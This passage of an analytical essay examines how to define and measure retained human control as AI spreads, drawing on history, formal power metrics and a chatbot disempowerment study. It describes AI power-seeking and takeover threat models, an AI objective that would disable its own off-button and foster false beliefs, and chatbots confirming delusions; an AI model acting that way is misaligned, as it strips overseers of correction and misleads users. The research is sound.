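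The rise in height may well be real, but there are several reasons to doubt what it implies. Many Romans of the early Empire cremated their dead, so the surviving skeletons are an unrepresentative sample of the population. Taller people also moved south as the Empire broke up, so part of the rise may be genetic. The city of Rome also shrank from perhaps a million people to some tens of thousands. With fewer people to feed and less crowding in towns, the survivors could grow taller even though the collapse was a disaster for those who lived through it. Koepke and Baten found a sizeable but not statistically significant association between population density and height.

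Other remains suggest that comfort declined. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005) reports that good pottery and tiled roofs disappeared from ordinary homes, and that even cattle became smaller. A peasant could have eaten better than his Roman ancestors and paid less tax while living in a worse house. Heights are evidence against the view that the end of the western Empire was simply bad for the people in it, but they fall well short of showing that it was good for them. Kemp does not expect a collapse today to be gentle, because modern people depend so heavily on complex systems and have such destructive weapons.

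### Printing

Printing tested the Catholic Church, an institution that existed to settle what people should believe. The Church kept its name and most of its offices and doctrine, but it lost its monopoly. By 1600 England, Scotland, Scandinavia and much of Germany had left it. Pope Paul IV issued the Church's official list of forbidden books in 1559, and it stayed in force until 1966, by which time it probably kept few Europeans from reading the books on it.

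Economists looking for the benefits of printing had found no trace of them in national income or productivity. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) compared cities instead. Those with a press by 1500 grew much faster than others over the next century, though they had not been growing faster beforehand. Printers may have chosen cities that were about to boom, so Dittmar also estimated the effect using each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. Early printers tended to set up near Mainz, and distance from it should have had little other effect on growth. This estimate also linked presses to faster growth.

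Faster city growth suggests that trade did well, but it is doubtful evidence of better welfare, since towns were usually less healthy than the countryside. The wars of religion were much worse for welfare. Printing helped Protestant ideas spread faster than the authorities could suppress them, though it did not cause the wars by itself. Estimates of the German lands' population loss in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) range from about 15 to 40 per cent. Around 1650, the surviving Church, the thriving printing towns and the devastation of Germany were all fair evidence of how Europe had adapted.

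The Ottoman Empire seems to have protected its institutions by restricting the printing press. Jews printed in Constantinople from the 1490s, but the state did not approve a press for Turkish in Arabic script until 1727. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin explain why the sultans readily adopted guns but were wary of printing. Religious authorities told people that the sultan's rule was legitimate, which made it cheaper for him to collect taxes. Mass printing threatened these authorities' control over learning, whereas guns strengthened the sultan without weakening the authorities.

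There is not enough evidence to conclude that the Ottomans deliberately banned printing. Kathryn Schwartz (2017) traced the supposed decrees against it mostly to European writers, and printers may have had little reason to start because readers were happy with manuscripts. Whatever the cause of the delay, the Ottoman state lasted until 1922 and had no war of religion on the German scale, so it scores very well on survival. But for most of that time, the Ottomans had barely begun the transition to print. A test of survival cannot distinguish a society that has adapted from one that has postponed adapting, which usually causes problems later.

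### What survival rewards

Competition complicates the measure further, because states survive partly by outdoing their rivals. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asks why territorial states replaced city-states, such as those of Italy, and leagues of cities, such as the Hanseatic League in northern Europe. Both had prospered from medieval trade but had lost out by about 1650. Spruyt argues that a king with undisputed authority inside fixed borders could stop his subjects from free riding, standardise coins and weights, and raise more for war. He could also make promises to other rulers that his subjects would have to keep, which a league of cities often could not do because it was unclear whom its negotiators represented.

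None of those advantages is in itself a benefit to the population. Spruyt does not claim that the territorial state arose as the best way to give individuals what they wanted, and he warns against inferring an institution's purpose from its existence. He does say that people "voted with their feet" by defecting to states or copying them, so survival is some evidence of what people preferred. But these were mainly the preferences of merchants and rulers, and the peasants who paid for the king's wars had much less chance to choose.

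Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe connect this kind of selection to technology in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). States have no higher authority to protect them, so they are under pressure to adopt whatever internal arrangements make them strong, and technology affects which arrangements those are. A government that refuses, perhaps because the arrangements are bad for its people, risks losing to one that accepts. In Tilly's history, this pressure happened to benefit ordinary people because a state's strength depended on them. If a new technology made a state strong without them, the same pressure would work against them. Early farming may be an example of competition favouring something that was bad for health. Farmers displaced foragers by outnumbering them, although farmers' skeletons suggest they were less healthy as children.

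Selection also distorts what historians can learn. In a hypothetical group of 100 states facing a new military technology, 60 tax their people heavily to pay for it, and half of these survive. The other 40 keep taxes low and their people comfortable, and only four survive. Heavy taxers make up 30 of the 34 survivors (88 per cent). Anyone studying only the survivors would conclude that societies adapted through heavy taxation, and would not see how comfortably people had lived in the 36 low-tax states that disappeared.

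Those 36 would also have fewer people to speak for them. A surviving state keeps archives, pays historians and teaches children that its survival was a good thing. The losers' papers are destroyed or kept in the winner's archive, catalogued by the winner. The history of Rome's Senate likewise comes largely from senators. Tacitus and Dio described in detail what their class lost under the emperors, but the provincials who may have preferred rule by emperors left nothing comparable.

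### Collapse and legal continuity

Measuring whether institutions survive is still useful because it detects some failures well. When a state collapses, courts stop hearing cases, officials go unpaid and nobody can enforce a contract. These failures are visible within weeks, long before the damage shows up in wages or life expectancy, and they leave little room for argument about baselines. A country can recover after losing all its institutions, as parts of the Roman West eventually did, but life is likely to be hard until it does.

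Legal continuity is a narrower and more precise test. A society passes if it changes its rules according to the rules already in force, and if a new government honours titles, debts and contracts made under the old one. Britain has passed since 1760. Even the Act that ended the aristocracy's veto was voted for by the Lords. Russia failed in 1918, when the Bolshevik government cancelled the tsar's debts and made the bonds of savers from Paris to Petrograd worthless. Legal continuity protects people who planned their lives around the old rules, but those people have included slaveholders.

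One test of whether democratic institutions have survived is whether elections are held on time. In Britain, the Parliament Act of 1911 left the Lords an absolute veto over any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, so the Commons cannot postpone an election indefinitely on its own. If a government did so anyway, everyone would know on the day the election was due. But if AI systems had taken over most government decisions, elections could still be held on schedule, and this test would not detect the change.

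## Defining retained human control

A test of retained human control has to measure whether people can still steer the economy, the state and culture, and reverse course, not only whether institutions such as elections remain in place. There is no standard formula for this, as there is for economic output or life expectancy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) points out that even writers who discuss losing control at length rarely define control or say what people would lose.

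### Whose control?

Suppose a dictator governs through AI systems that obey every order. The dictator has more control than any previous ruler, and the public has almost none. A measure of humanity's control would show no loss to machines, because a human still decides, but a measure of political inclusion would show a severe loss. The public's control seems the better thing to track when judging a country, though this combines influence lost to other people with influence lost to machines, and the two probably need different remedies.

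One person's control can also conflict with another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an AI assistant that helps one user can reduce a bystander's control over the future. The paper measures that loss against a counterfactual, so measuring control requires a baseline, just as measuring changes in wages does.

A public's control is harder to define than a person's. A very weak requirement is that something happens if everybody wants it. A much stronger one is that it happens if a bare majority wants it, but liberal democracies are designed not to meet that requirement. For example, courts and property rights would prevent a majority from simply ordering a particular company to shut a data centre. A large majority that cared a great deal could probably get a law passed eventually. A usable definition therefore has to specify how large the majority must be and how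 long it may have to wait.

Chin and colleagues add that control exists at different levels. A driver who lets a navigation system choose every turn has given up control of the route but still chooses the destination. People can lose control of many small decisions and still control the large ones, although they might lose control of those too if the small ones add up.

### Having options, using them and getting results

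A town may have the legal power to close a polluting factory but never use it. A neighbouring town without that power may still get the cleaner air it wants because its factory happens to go bankrupt. Only a town that closed its factory and got cleaner air would have control in every sense. The dispute over American public opinion concerned a similar distinction between influencing policy and merely liking the result.

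Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that are certain to be met anyway. For example, a government that wants cleaner rivers has control in this sense if it can set a plausible target that wouldn't be met without its efforts, and reliably meet it. They list four requirements for this kind of control.

- It has to be able to choose that goal, and to change it later.
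- It needs a working control loop, in which inspectors test the water, ministers set limits and regulators fine polluters.
- It needs enough capacity for the range of problems that come up, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. Three inspectors cannot watch a thousand factories.
- The inspectors' own goals have to be close enough to the government's, which they may not be if each inspector hopes for a job at a factory.

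Control can fail at any of these points without anyone else gaining it. AI could cause such a failure just by disrupting the loop, for example by flooding the inspectors with convincing false reports.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, defines disempowerment by outcomes and leaves out capacities. It counts people as "situationally disempowered" when, for instance, a discussion with an AI assistant unconsciously pressures them into a view on the environment that isn't their own. Someone who forgets how to do a task because an AI does it is not disempowered in this sense. The definition is reasonable for a single conversation, which is all the researchers could see. Over decades, it would miss an important loss of control, because people who no longer know how to run a power grid or a court cannot easily take it back.

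Whether people can regain control is important enough to measure separately from how much control they have now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses one number, from 0 to 1, for how much effective influence people have at a given time, and another for the estimated probability that they keep or regain it. A country under a temporary emergency government may score low on the first and high on the second. The paper also says that people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component. This is sensible because no modern society would meet that requirement.

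### What disempowerment is

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses two older ideas of power to separate three kinds of loss. One person has "power over" another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things.

Domination means someone has illegitimate power over you. Legitimacy matters because a good basketball coach has a lot of power over the team without disempowering anyone. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, through democratic consultation or even through the whims of one dictator.

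Disenfranchisement is nearly the opposite of retained human control. It can happen to people who live comfortably, so measures of income and health would mostly detect incapacitation instead.

Bales also shows why a more powerful AI does not automatically mean weaker people. One party can dominate only if another is dominated, but one party can become able to do more without making anyone else less able. A researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients. Evidence that AI systems have become very capable therefore isn't evidence that people have lost anything. For people to lose out, something further has to happen, such as AI systems taking resources that people rely on, or getting what they need more easily by force than by trade. Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting it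 is speculative.

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, and sets aside the slower case in which the world becomes too complex for people to shape. The three categories still describe where a slow loss of control might end, but they do not determine whether that loss would be bad. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

A footnote explains why the definition of retained control includes the ability to reverse course. If AI systems carried out a human plan after humans were gone, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation, much as a dead person controls an estate through a will. Living people who had handed their affairs to machines with instructions they could not change would be in much the same position.

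### Counting the outcomes a person can cause

Researchers in robotics and AI have tried to put numbers on control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted a general measure of how well placed an animal or robot is, whatever it happens to need. One inspiration was the board game Othello, in which players do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting moves is not enough, because different moves can have the same effect. Their measure, which they call empowerment, is

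empowerment = max I(A; S),

where A is the sequence of actions that a person takes over the next n steps and S is what the person perceives at the end of them. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that S reveals about A:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].

Here p(a) is the probability that the person chooses the actions a, p(s|a) is the probability of perceiving s after those actions, and p(s) is the overall probability of perceiving s. The sum runs over every combination of a and s, and "max" means choosing the probabilities p(a) that make the result as large as possible. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, which is the most information that a channel such as a telephone line can carry. In this case, the channel runs from a person's actions to what the person later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe the idea more simply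 as the options an agent has and can sense that it has.

Suppose a machine has four buttons, and each leads to a different outcome. If a person presses each button a quarter of the time, every outcome has p(s) = 1/4, and p(s|a) is 1 for the outcome that button a produces. The empowerment is log₂ (1 / ¼) = 2 bits, equivalent to two free yes-or-no choices. If the machine is then rewired so that two buttons lead to one outcome and two to another, empowerment falls to 1 bit, even though the person can still press any of the four. Counting the buttons would miss this loss, just as counting the candidates on a ballot would miss that all of them would govern in the same way.

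With the original wiring restored but the labels removed, each button still leads reliably to its own outcome, so p(s|a) has not changed and empowerment is still 2 bits. But a person who wants a particular outcome can only guess which button to press, so empowerment overstates the person's control. The person could learn the wiring by pressing the buttons repeatedly, so this error matters most for choices that people make once or can't undo. The error would disappear if the machine reshuffled the wiring at random before every press, because each outcome would then have a probability of a quarter whichever button the person pressed, and empowerment would correctly fall to zero.

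### Averaging over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from what a person could achieve. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, but their measure applies equally well to people. They write it in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(R, s) − R(s)].

The state s is the person's present situation. R represents one possible goal by scoring how well each situation serves it. V(R, s) is the total score the person would collect from s onwards by acting as well as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because nobody can change the present, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

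Suppose each outcome lasts forever and its score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person with only one possible outcome can expect a score of 1/2. Someone who can pick the better of two can expect 2/3, and someone who can pick the best of four can expect 4/5.

An advantage of POWER as a measure is that it accounts for whether a decision can be undone. Turner and colleagues prove that if two situations can each be reached from the other in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when scores run from 0 to 1, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. By this measure, a patient society that hands a decision to a machine loses almost no POWER if it can take the decision back at once, but may lose a great deal if it can't.

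The measure's weakness is that it depends on which goals are included. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable choice of goals can make almost any situation look powerful, even a dead end if that is all anyone wants. Someone measuring a society's POWER would have to decide which futures its people might want, and a government could make itself look good by keeping the list short.

POWER also fails the test of the unlabelled buttons. V assumes that the person acts as well as possible, so the score stays at 4/5 even if they have no idea which button to press. Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action would have the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. In an appendix, they replace the best possible course of action with the best one the person knows about. Someone who presses at random then scores 1/2,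 the same as someone with no choice.

### Including what people know

A third measure has people's knowledge built into it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where g is one of the goals that the person might have and the sum runs over all of them. V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it, given how they and everyone else are likely to behave. The exponent ζ, the Greek letter zeta, is greater than 1 and rewards reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two gambles. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2.

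The estimate of V(g) assumes that people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and may have wrong expectations about others. It also assumes that they plan for the worst action the machine has not committed to avoiding. An unlabelled button commits the machine to nothing, so the person presses at random and gets the desired outcome a quarter of the time. The score is log₂ (4 × (1/4)²) = −2 bits. The table compares the measures.

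| The machine | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Human power metric, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labelled buttons, four outcomes | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Four labelled buttons, two outcomes | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Four unlabelled buttons, four outcomes | 2 | 0.80 | −2 |
| Four buttons, always the same outcome | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only the human power metric falls when the buttons are unlabelled. It arguably falls too far, because the person steers nothing in either of the last two rows, yet the scores differ by 2 bits. The gap comes from ζ, and with ζ = 1 both rows would score zero. So the metric partly measures predictability, which is worth having but isn't the same as control.

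Extra options can also reduce the score, because people make mistakes. In one version of Heitzig and Potham's model, a person who chooses fairly well among four options has 1.6 bits of power. Power peaks at about 2.4 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, because the person so often picks the wrong one. Empowerment would instead keep rising, reaching 6.6 bits with 100 options.

Heitzig and Potham revised the metric in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The revised version still includes what people know and expect, but it requires that the present situation always satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps a person's score at or above zero. If the possible goals are the four outcomes plus leaving things as they are, the unlabelled buttons score about 0.3 bits and the labelled ones about 2.3, ignoring a small discount for delay.

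### One powerful person among many

The 2026 version combines individual scores into one for the whole population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. Each person adds a penalty to the sum, and the penalty shrinks towards zero as their power grows.

Suppose 1,000 people have 1 bit of power each and ξ is 1. Their penalties sum to 500, and P is about −9.0. If 999 of them then lose their only choice and the last becomes a ruler with 10,000 bits, average power rises from 1 bit to 10, but P falls to about −10.0. The penalties of the 999 have doubled, and the ruler's is already practically zero, so no increase in the ruler's power could make up for the loss.

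Smaller trades are still possible. With ξ = 1, benefits to one other person who started with 1 bit can never justify taking someone's last bit, but benefits to two such people can. With ξ = 2, even benefits to three such people cannot. Protecting one person's last choice against the combined gains of 50 million fellow citizens would require a ξ of about 26. Heitzig and Potham defend strong protection by appealing to minimal individual rights, but the formula does not determine how strong it should be.

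The sum makes historical comparisons awkward, because every additional person with finite power lowers P. England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, which would reduce P by about 1.7 bits even if everyone had as much power as before. A historian would need to divide the sum by the number of people.

A more serious gap is that the formula adds up the power of individuals. In a free election with 30 million voters, each voter has almost no chance of deciding the result, even though together they can remove a government. The sum therefore barely distinguishes a free election from a rigged one. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead measure the power of groups to reach shared goals, and a measure of a public's control would probably have to do that.

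Power also varies over time. For the long run they use

L = −log₂ E [(Σ γ^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ],

where t is the present, u runs over the present and future dates, P(u) is the population's power at date u, and E averages over the ways the future could go. The weight γ makes later dates count for less, η (eta) penalises periods of low power, and ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty. Suppose there are only two dates, both count equally, the future is certain and η is 1. If P is 1 at both dates, then L is 0. If P is 2 and then 0, L is −0.3, although the average is the same. So a society that enjoyed a burst of control before losing it would score worse than one that kept a moderate amount.

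Heitzig and Potham designed these formulas as goals for AI systems, and their own analysis shows that a high score can coexist with a worrying lack of control. An AI that pursued the goal would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. People may then have many options but be unable to fully reverse course. The AI might also encourage false beliefs about what other people will do, if those beliefs made people better at getting what they want.

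All three measures need a list of possible situations and the probability that each action leads from one to another. In all five runs of an experiment with the 2025 metric, a simulated robot on a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Nobody can write down such a model for a country, let alone for Britain in 1840, so the formulas are more useful for checking a definition than for producing a historical series.

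### A record without test cases

Even with perfect data, we could learn little from the past about how often societies keep control when machines can make their decisions. In every earlier transition, people still did the work and made the decisions. Steam engines replaced muscle, and printing presses copied what people had written. When groups such as the British aristocracy lost power, they lost it to other people, because nothing else could hold it. Humanity's control over civilisation was therefore never seriously in question.

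To estimate how often something survives a danger, a researcher needs cases that faced the danger. Farming, printing, steam and electricity did not test whether control would pass to machines. The number of relevant cases is closer to zero, and with no cases the record cannot rule out any failure rate. Even if all four had been independent tests and people had kept control every time, the evidence would be weak. By the usual 95 per cent standard, four successes would rule out only failure rates above about 53 per cent, since a process that fails 53 per cent of the time still succeeds four times in a row about one time in twenty.

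The historical record does not support a confident prediction that people will either keep or lose control of machines. It contains no example of a society losing control to them. Computers have made some decisions on their own for decades, such as trades on stock exchanges, but these cases are recent and narrow, and people can still switch the programs off.

### Did people lose control long ago?

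Some critics reject the premise that people were in control before AI. Dominic Leggett's poster *Feeding the Beast* (2021) argues that corporate capitalism may already be a dangerous superintelligence. On this view, anything that turns inputs into outputs by following rules is a computer, even if it isn't made of silicon. A market qualifies because it turns supply and demand into an allocation of goods.

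Leggett then gives three reasons why this machine pursues profit above human welfare. Limited liability means shareholders risk only what they invest, so most of them care only about the return. Managers have to put shareholders first or risk their jobs. And companies that earn the highest returns attract capital and expand, while more scrupulous competitors shrink. The system also protects itself by buying political influence. The publisher Tim O'Reilly had made a similar argument in an earlier book, describing the market as a machine that resists attempts to regain control of it.

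People make the same complaint about bureaucracies, where every official follows the rules and nobody can change the result. Chin and colleagues agree that loss of control, as they define it, was possible long before AI. They also report the more radical view that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it.

This argument has considerable merit. Nobody set out to make the water in some industrial towns filthy, and few of the people who drank it could do anything about it. If control means getting what one wants, people have often lacked it. But Leggett's machine consists of people. A company stops if its staff leave, and a market stops if nobody trades. O'Reilly concedes that the market still depends on its partnership with humans. If control instead means having options, people kept it jointly, even though few could use it alone and organising everyone was often impossible. An economy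 run by AI systems would break with the past because it would not need people's cooperation.

If Leggett is right, the historical record does contain variation in human control, and historians could study how often people regained influence over a system that had escaped them, and how long it took. Possible examples are Britain's 1847 law limiting the factory hours of women and young people to ten a day, and the US Supreme Court's breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. But the claim that societies kept control through past transitions would be false, so nobody could use it to reassure people about AI. The baseline would also be lower, because people would have less control for AI to take away, and much of the present worry would be an old worry about concentrated wealth and power.

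Leggett's view would also offer some comfort. Living standards rose enormously while markets and corporations grew, so perhaps people can live well without being in charge. But corporations and governments depended on people throughout, and people used that dependence to regain influence. Past success in restraining corporations is good evidence about AI only to the extent that people will still have something to withhold.

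## Observing human control as AI spreads

The paper that introduced gradual disempowerment lists measures researchers could use to track whether people are losing influence, including AI's share of national output, the number of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the share of the content people consume that is human-made, the complexity of legislation, and how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. All but the last two measure how much AI does, so researchers would need further evidence to determine how much control people have.

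### AI's share of the economy

The national accounts divide income between labour and capital, and don't list AI separately. A company's income from using AI appears mostly as its own profit, or as revenue for the firms that sold it software and computing power. Adding up the sales of AI companies would miss the value their customers get, and would count the wages of their human staff as AI's share. Even a good figure would be hard to interpret. A rise would show that more production depends on AI, but that needn't mean people have less control over it, since nearly all production already depends on electricity and people still control it.

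The labour share is at least available every quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US share at 52.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau later put it at 52.8 per cent, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. On a different measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of all domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

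A falling labour share is what one would expect if AI were replacing workers, but much of the fall came before chatbots existed. Hiring Lab, which studies the labour market, puts the share at 65 per cent in the early 1950s. The latest drop also has a more ordinary explanation. Because the labour share is pay divided by the value of output,

change in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour − growth in output prices.

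In the year to the second quarter of 2026, pay at US businesses rose by 3.6 per cent, productivity by 2.1 per cent and prices by 4.7 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Labour's share of income therefore fell by 3.2 per cent (3.6 − 2.1 − 4.7 = −3.2), or a little under two percentage points. If prices had risen by 2.4 per cent, as they did in 2025, the share would have fallen by only 0.9 per cent with the same growth in pay and productivity. So most of the drop came from businesses raising their prices much faster than their labour costs rose.

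If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast and total hours should be falling. Instead, output per hour grew at about its average rate since 1947, and hours rose slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows that productivity growth was still ordinary in the third quarter. AI may have contributed in other ways, such as by raising chip sellers' profits, but these figures don't look like mass replacement.

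The labour share can also fall because a self-employed worker has become more productive and kept the proceeds. The bureau cannot separate a self-employed person's pay from their profit, so it assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Suppose employees average $50 an hour and a freelance designer works 2,000 hours a year. The bureau counts $100,000 as pay. If AI enables the designer to earn $300,000, the other $200,000 counts as non-labour income, and the labour share falls slightly. The labour share can also stay the same when people lose control of decisions, as it would if a bank kept all its loan officers on full pay while they approved whatever an AI system recommended.

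### Decisions, culture and law

Companies do not normally publish how many of their decisions AI makes, and it is unclear how they would count them. A manager who picks one of three AI-drafted plans has made a decision, but only among options that the AI chose. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes the nearest thing to a measure, a score for use inside organisations. All seven authors work for the AI company G42 or its subsidiary Inception. The score runs from 0 to 1,000 and combines the amount of text AI systems process for a person or team, how often that person or team uses AI, how complex the tasks are and how autonomously the AI works. Repetitive requests count for less.

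Rajah and colleagues illustrate the score with invented scenarios, so it offers no evidence yet about real companies. A rise would show that AI was doing more demanding work with less supervision, which is more informative than a count of users. But the score would also rise if a manager handed routine purchasing to AI to spend more time on strategy.

An obvious measure of human control over culture is the share of new articles, songs or videos that people made. Nobody has comprehensive figures, because much AI content is unlabelled and detection software makes mistakes. Counting production can also mislead, because AI could make 90 per cent of new songs but account for only 5 per cent of the time people spend listening to new songs. The proposal sensibly refers to widely consumed content. But this would still miss the influence of recommendation algorithms, which could determine which songs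 became popular even if people wrote all of them.

The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can understand the law, and it is easier to measure, by counting words and cross-references in statutes. Laws were growing longer well before AI could draft them, so any further rise should be compared with the earlier trend. Complexity may also be becoming a less reliable proxy. A citizen with an AI assistant may cope better with a complicated tax code than their parents did with a simpler one, and a parliament could pass a short, clear bill that AI wrote and no member had thought about. A more direct test is to ask members what the bill they voted for would do.

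The warning sign for democratic mechanisms is a fall in the public's influence. Researchers still collect expert ratings of democracy and study whether policy follows public opinion, but both measures have the same weaknesses that made them hard to interpret before AI. Neither is designed to distinguish influence lost to AI from influence lost to other people.

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a single index of power over AI, partly modelled on V-Dem's ratings of democracy. It would compare groups such as technology companies and civil society on where their power comes from, how they use it, how far it extends and how strong it is. The index is still a framework and has no scores yet. Kim and colleagues want a varied panel of experts to choose the indicators using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see a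 summary of the group's answers in between.

The index would help detect a company that gains power at the public's expense. However, it deliberately measures the power of groups of people and leaves out the power of algorithms. If every group lost influence to AI systems at the same rate, the disparities between them might not change.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, instead gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with related news. These indicators could show that AI is becoming indispensable. But AI can gain influence without people losing any, so the site would need separate evidence of whether they are.

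### When using AI makes people more powerful

The main objection to these indicators is that people can adopt AI without being disempowered. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that people whose code is all written by AI are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and that many would be glad of the help. For example, a biologist who can't program gains an ability when AI writes all the code to analyse her data. She chooses the question, checks the answer against cases she already understands, and can stop whenever she likes. A bank might also have AI write all its code, but if it runs its payments on code that none of its staff could repair, it can no longer do without the AI.

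The objection seems right, and it applies to every statistic that counts only use. Heavy use could still be unsafe, though, since the biologist could end up like the bank after ten years of building on code she can't read. The post suggests adding evidence such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job, and gives three signs of disempowerment to look for.

One sign that people are losing control is that they can no longer predict what a system will do. Researchers could describe some new cases to a benefits official, ask what the AI would decide in each, and compare the answers with the AI's actual decisions. The post's example is an artist, who has more power when they can realise a particular vision than when they pick from whatever an image generator produces. Prediction is only part of control, since a prisoner can predict the prison timetable perfectly without having any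 say in it.

The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered. This is cheap and detects frustrations that outsiders would miss, but it only works if people notice that they have lost power.

The most promising suggestion is to plant errors. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and a human has to approve each one. A careful overseer who catches 80 per cent of errors rejects 8 decisions, while a careless one who catches 10 per cent rejects 1, so both approve more than 99 per cent. If a tester plants 50 more errors, the careful overseer catches about 40 of them and the careless one about 5. The test can reveal rubber-stamping even when the AI is usually right, which is when people are most tempted to stop checking.

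A reply to the post notes that planted errors will mostly be the kinds testers expect. Tests that use them also miss failures caused by an organisation's incentives. An overseer may spot a problem but keep quiet for fear of legal liability, or report it and nobody acts for months. A better test would follow each planted error until someone corrected the decision, and record how long that took.

### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

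The largest study of individuals so far is *Who's in Charge?*, which covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of its researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values.

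A conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases include those where the AI confirms a delusion, or where someone systematically relies on it for moral judgements or hands it decisions across many parts of their life. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. These approximate rates come from Anthropic's own account of the study.

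| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severely distorted beliefs. The risk also varies by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

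The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018 per cent or so, they had taken actions that did not seem to be their own, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted, then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

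The rates of severe potential could be too high or too low. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, so that standard counts a "moderate" as agreeing with a "severe". Because severe cases are so rare, even small errors matter. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting someone's beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases in that row. The study also covers only one company's product, and it looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone grew more dependent over time.

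### Rising rates and high ratings

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase.

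The upward trend could still come from a change in who rates conversations and why. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model prevents 200 of those complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5 per cent to more than 6 per cent, though nobody has become more dependent. People may also have grown more willing to discuss their problems with a chatbot. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that people are losing control.

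People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it concerned their beliefs, values or actions. Approval fell below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that people had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. But it stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them.

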